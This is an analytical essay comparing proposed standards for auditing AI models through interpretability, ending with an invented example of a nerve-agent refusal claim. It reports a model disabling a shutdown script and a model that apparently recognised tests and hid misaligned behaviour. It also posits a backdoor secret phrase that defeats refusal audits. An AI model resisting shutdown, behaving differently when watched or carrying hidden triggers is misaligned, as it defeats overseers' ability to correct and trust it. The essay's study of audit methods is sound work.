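Seth and Sankarapu give no source for the other two minimums. They also do not say how to calculate the standard deviation of the refusal rate, and the required cut in refusals depends heavily on the method. If a model refuses 99% of requests, the standard deviation across single responses is √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 10 percentage points, so removing the components would have to cut refusals by about 15 points. Across batches of 100 requests, the standard deviation is only about 1 point, so a cut of about 1.5 points would be enough.

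The minimum for the before-and-after comparison is weaker still, because noise alone would produce a positive difference about half the time if safety training had no effect on the measurement. A good model could also fail the comparison if it learned to recognise dangerous requests in its original training and only later learned to refuse them.

Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, whose researchers develop interpretability tools, so they stand to benefit if regulators ask for this kind of evidence. That is another reason for an independent body to set the minimum scores, as they propose.

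Seth and Sankarapu take most seriously the objection that the pilot would replace one "fragile assurance" with another. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence is too weak for the conclusion drawn. A probe score could be reproducible and still reveal little about safety. They reply that no single measurement is decisive and that agreement between three gives more assurance than any one of them. They add that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove instead of accepting weaker evidence.

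The second part of this reply is more convincing than the first. The three measurements may use the same dangerous requests, and the before-and-after comparison reuses the probe or the circuit, so one flaw could affect all of them. The pilot also excludes any claim that an evaluator cannot check on test data. That rule seems to exclude "this model has no hidden objective", although claims like this are the reason Seth and Sankarapu want mechanistic evidence.

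They consider probes and smaller-scale patching feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They describe as aspirational full patching on models with more than 405 billion parameters and comparisons that need the model from before safety training.

### Agreement between analyses

Mahale would let developers choose their methods but require them to show that the result does not depend on the choice. Developers would have to list the defensible settings, show that enough of the analyses agree, and publish the program that turns circuits into written statements. They would also have to report the flip rate and break down the results by factors such as circuit size.

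The program that writes the statements is open to criticism because broader categories produce more agreement. Mahale calls it the most attackable choice in the study and tried nine other ways of dividing the circuits into size classes. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%. Leaving size out of the statement lowered the rate to 57%, which is still far too high to justify filing the statement.

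The amount of computation required may be a bigger problem. Mahale describes the agreement calculation as needing little computation compared with the circuit searches, but a developer would have to run those searches first. Mahale ran them under 1,320 combinations of settings on one very small model. A standards body could shorten the list, but it would then have to decide which settings are defensible, a decision Mahale designed the procedure to avoid.

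### Shared review guidelines

Lan and colleagues, most of whom are affiliated with the company Martian, want a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticism, and use that evidence to debate proposed guidelines. Users could trace a claim back to its assumptions and be warned if one turned out to be false. Points that repeatedly proved useful would become guidelines for professional auditors, though Lan and colleagues set no pass marks. Their early examples are fairly basic, such as testing on full or random data instead of hand-picked cases.

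The paper uses a hypothetical audit to show what such guidelines could add. Researchers claim to have found the components that a hospital model uses to recognise heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The auditors check the prompts, confirm that altering the symptoms lowers the model's accuracy, and reproduce the main results with new random seeds. Then they notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they instead use the difference between the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect. The auditors do not accept the study until the researchers repeat it with a better metric.

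The auditors reproduced the results before they found the mistake. In Seth and Sankarapu's pilot, the evaluator repeats the measurements using the developer's published code, so the evaluator could miss a badly chosen metric.

Some researchers object that it is too early for standards, or that standards would discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should cover only minimal requirements and stay open to revision, and that nobody should rely on the system until it has been tested in practice. That is sensible for a research field, but a developer needs to know which rules will apply when it files. A regulator could adopt a dated version of the guidelines, as it would with a technical standard.

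### Private certification

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes using mechanistic evidence outside regulation, as a basis for private certificates, insurance and purchasing contracts. Two of its three authors also wrote the audit-gap paper. It recommends that developers design models for inspection from the start, with separate modules and "audit hooks" that keep permanent logs linking each output to the circuits behind it. A certifier could repeat the same interventions on every new version, and an insurer could examine the circuits that matter most for safety.

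The main risk they identify is "explanation theater", persuasive accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny. They propose requiring causal tests and better benchmarks, starting with trial audits of medium-sized open models. But they offer no thresholds or experiments, and they acknowledge that activation patching does not yet scale to the largest models. An insurer would also need to know how often models with a given internal measurement later cause losses, and it would have few past cases to learn from.

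### Approving a use instead of a mechanism

Konrad and colleagues want regulators to approve specific uses of AI rather than whole models, because the same system can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution to one managerial problem.

Their proposed standard, Verification Coverage, has six requirements:

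- Real use stays within the approved domain.
- Somebody can check the outputs.
- Somebody monitors for failures after release.
- A named party is responsible.
- People affected can obtain reasons and appeal.
- The operator has set out in advance when and how it will restrict or withdraw the system.

Each requirement scores 1 if the operator has met and documented it, and 0 if not. The overall score for a deployment *d* is the lowest of the six:

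VC(*d*) = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄, *v*₅, *v*₆)

A single zero therefore blocks approval, however good the other five scores are. According to the paper, the monitoring requirement would block the large majority of AI medical devices already on the American market. The paper does not define the threshold for a score of 1. For example, it suggests measuring the first requirement by the share of queries that fall within the approved domain, but does not say what share is enough.

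Critics could object that a regulator may have to look inside a model to discover a deceptive objective. Konrad and colleagues agree that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct signal of such an objective, but they do not think it should decide every approval. To support their position, they cite the 53-point gap from Basu and colleagues' study of medical messages. That figure has problems, and the study examined how to correct a model's errors rather than whether to approve the model.

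Their argument better supports the claim that understanding a model is not enough, since a well-understood model can still be unfit for a hospital if nobody monitors it there. But five of the six requirements concern the organisation around the model, and these do little to protect against a model that hides its failures.

### The pragmatic view

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, advises researchers to start with the simplest method that might work and judge it on a task with a checkable result. This advice implies a standard that an auditor could use. The team no longer thinks that methods that examine a model's internals are inherently more rigorous than others.

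One of its examples uses no evidence from the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they specified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

In the second example, internal access was essential. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and far more complex sparse autoencoders did no better. Changing activations can have side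 effects, which the DeepMind team says are hard to rule out, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave after release.

One commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that a focus on near-term usefulness steers people away from fundamental discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly complains that comparing interpretability with simpler methods rewards whatever performs best, whether or not it adds to understanding. That complaint matters less for an audit, where known error rates are more useful than a deep explanation. But the simpler methods may not remain available, since some newer models can solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

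### Proofs

The strictest proposals would replace sampling with proof. A network that picks the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 99 has 100 million possible inputs, so an auditor could run every one and know the accuracy exactly. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that. But if the auditor knows how the network works, a proof may be able to cover many inputs at once.

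*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) as a program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A faithful explanation gives a higher guarantee and a shorter proof, while a bad one gives a guarantee that is weak but still true. A developer therefore cannot raise the score with a misleading explanation, whereas it can raise interchange accuracy that way if the alignment map is flexible.

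The 2024 experiments used single-layer transformers on the task of finding the largest number. The main obstacle was the small errors left wherever the explanation was incomplete. A proof has to hold even if these errors combine in the worst possible way, so its guarantee weakens as they accumulate.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something different, which is that a circuit matches the full network. They choose some reference images and require that

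|circuit's output − network's output| ≤ *δ*

for every image within a set distance of a reference image. To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than *δ*. They compared this method with an ordinary search that tests only sampled images.

| Images | Circuits from the ordinary search that held for all nearby images | Average time, ordinary search | Average time, search with proof |
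| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

Most circuits that looked faithful on the sampled images failed on some nearby image. Every circuit found by the search with proof stayed faithful, and these circuits were only slightly larger.

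Lan and colleagues would test a circuit for unnecessary components by checking that removing any one component makes it worse. Hadad and colleagues also show that this common test can miss some. Suppose a circuit has three components, with values *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of *x*₁ cancel out, so the output always equals *x*₂. Removing any single component makes some outputs wrong, but removing both copies of *x*₁ leaves every output unchanged.

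These were small image networks of the kind researchers use to compare verification software. Hadad and colleagues say such software is improving quickly but is still limited for state-of-the-art models. Language adds another difficulty. Two images are close if their pixels have similar values, but it is less clear what should count as close to a written request.

### One claim under seven standards

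Suppose a developer claims that its model, with 30 billion parameters, refuses at least 98% of requests for help with making nerve agents. A company wants to use the model as a chemistry tutor in schools. The evidence, all of it invented, is as follows:

- The model refused 2,970 of 3,000 requests that the evaluator had kept secret, or 99%.
- A probe recognises the dangerous requests with an AUROC of 0.97, up from 0.91 before safety training. A simple text classifier that reads only the requests also scores 0.97.
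- Removing 12 components lowers the refusal rate from 99% to 69%. The developer tested this with one set of prompts and did not try the method on an untrained network.
- The developer states that the refusals come from the middle layers, and 62% of the defensible analyses agree.
- The tutoring company meets five of the six Verification Coverage requirements but has no rule for withdrawing the system.

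| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seth and Sankarapu's pilot | Pass, if the evaluator reproduces the results | The evidence meets all three minimums |
| Mahale's filing procedure | The developer may not file the statement about the middle layers | 62% is below even the loosest requirement of 80% |
| Lan and colleagues' guidelines | The developer must do more work | It used one set of prompts and no null model |
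| Sengupta and colleagues' certification | No certificate yet | The model has no logs linking its refusals to circuits |
| Konrad and colleagues' Verification Coverage | The company may not use the model as a tutor | It has no rule for withdrawal |
| The pragmatic view | The refusal rate counts, but the probe adds nothing | The text classifier does equally well |
| Proof | Not established | Nobody has proved the claim |

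Some of these verdicts are compatible because they answer different questions. The pilot tests whether the model refuses and whether its internals fit that behaviour, while Mahale's procedure tests the developer's claim about where the refusals come from. If the developer removed that claim, Mahale's objection would no longer apply, but the refusals would be left unexplained. The tutoring company could satisfy Konrad and colleagues by writing a withdrawal rule, which would not require changing the model.

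The pilot and the pragmatic view differ more seriously over the probe. The refusal rate is acceptable evidence under both, but the probe counts as further support in the pilot and is worth no more than the text classifier on the pragmatic view. The pragmatic view is more persuasive here, because a probe that only recognises dangerous wording does not show that the model will refuse.

Suppose the model stops refusing whenever a request contains a secret phrase that none of the 3,000 test requests included. The pilot would still pass the model. Mahale's procedure would also miss the problem if all the analyses used prompts without the phrase, however closely they agreed. Lan and colleagues' reviewers would find it only if somebody thought to look for it. Under Verification Coverage, the company could withdraw the tutor only after somebody noticed the misuse.

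Even a correct proof of the developer's claim might not rule out the phrase, because the model could still refuse at least 98% of requests like those in the test. To rule it out, the developer would have to prove the much stronger claim that the model refuses every such request, whatever other text comes with it.
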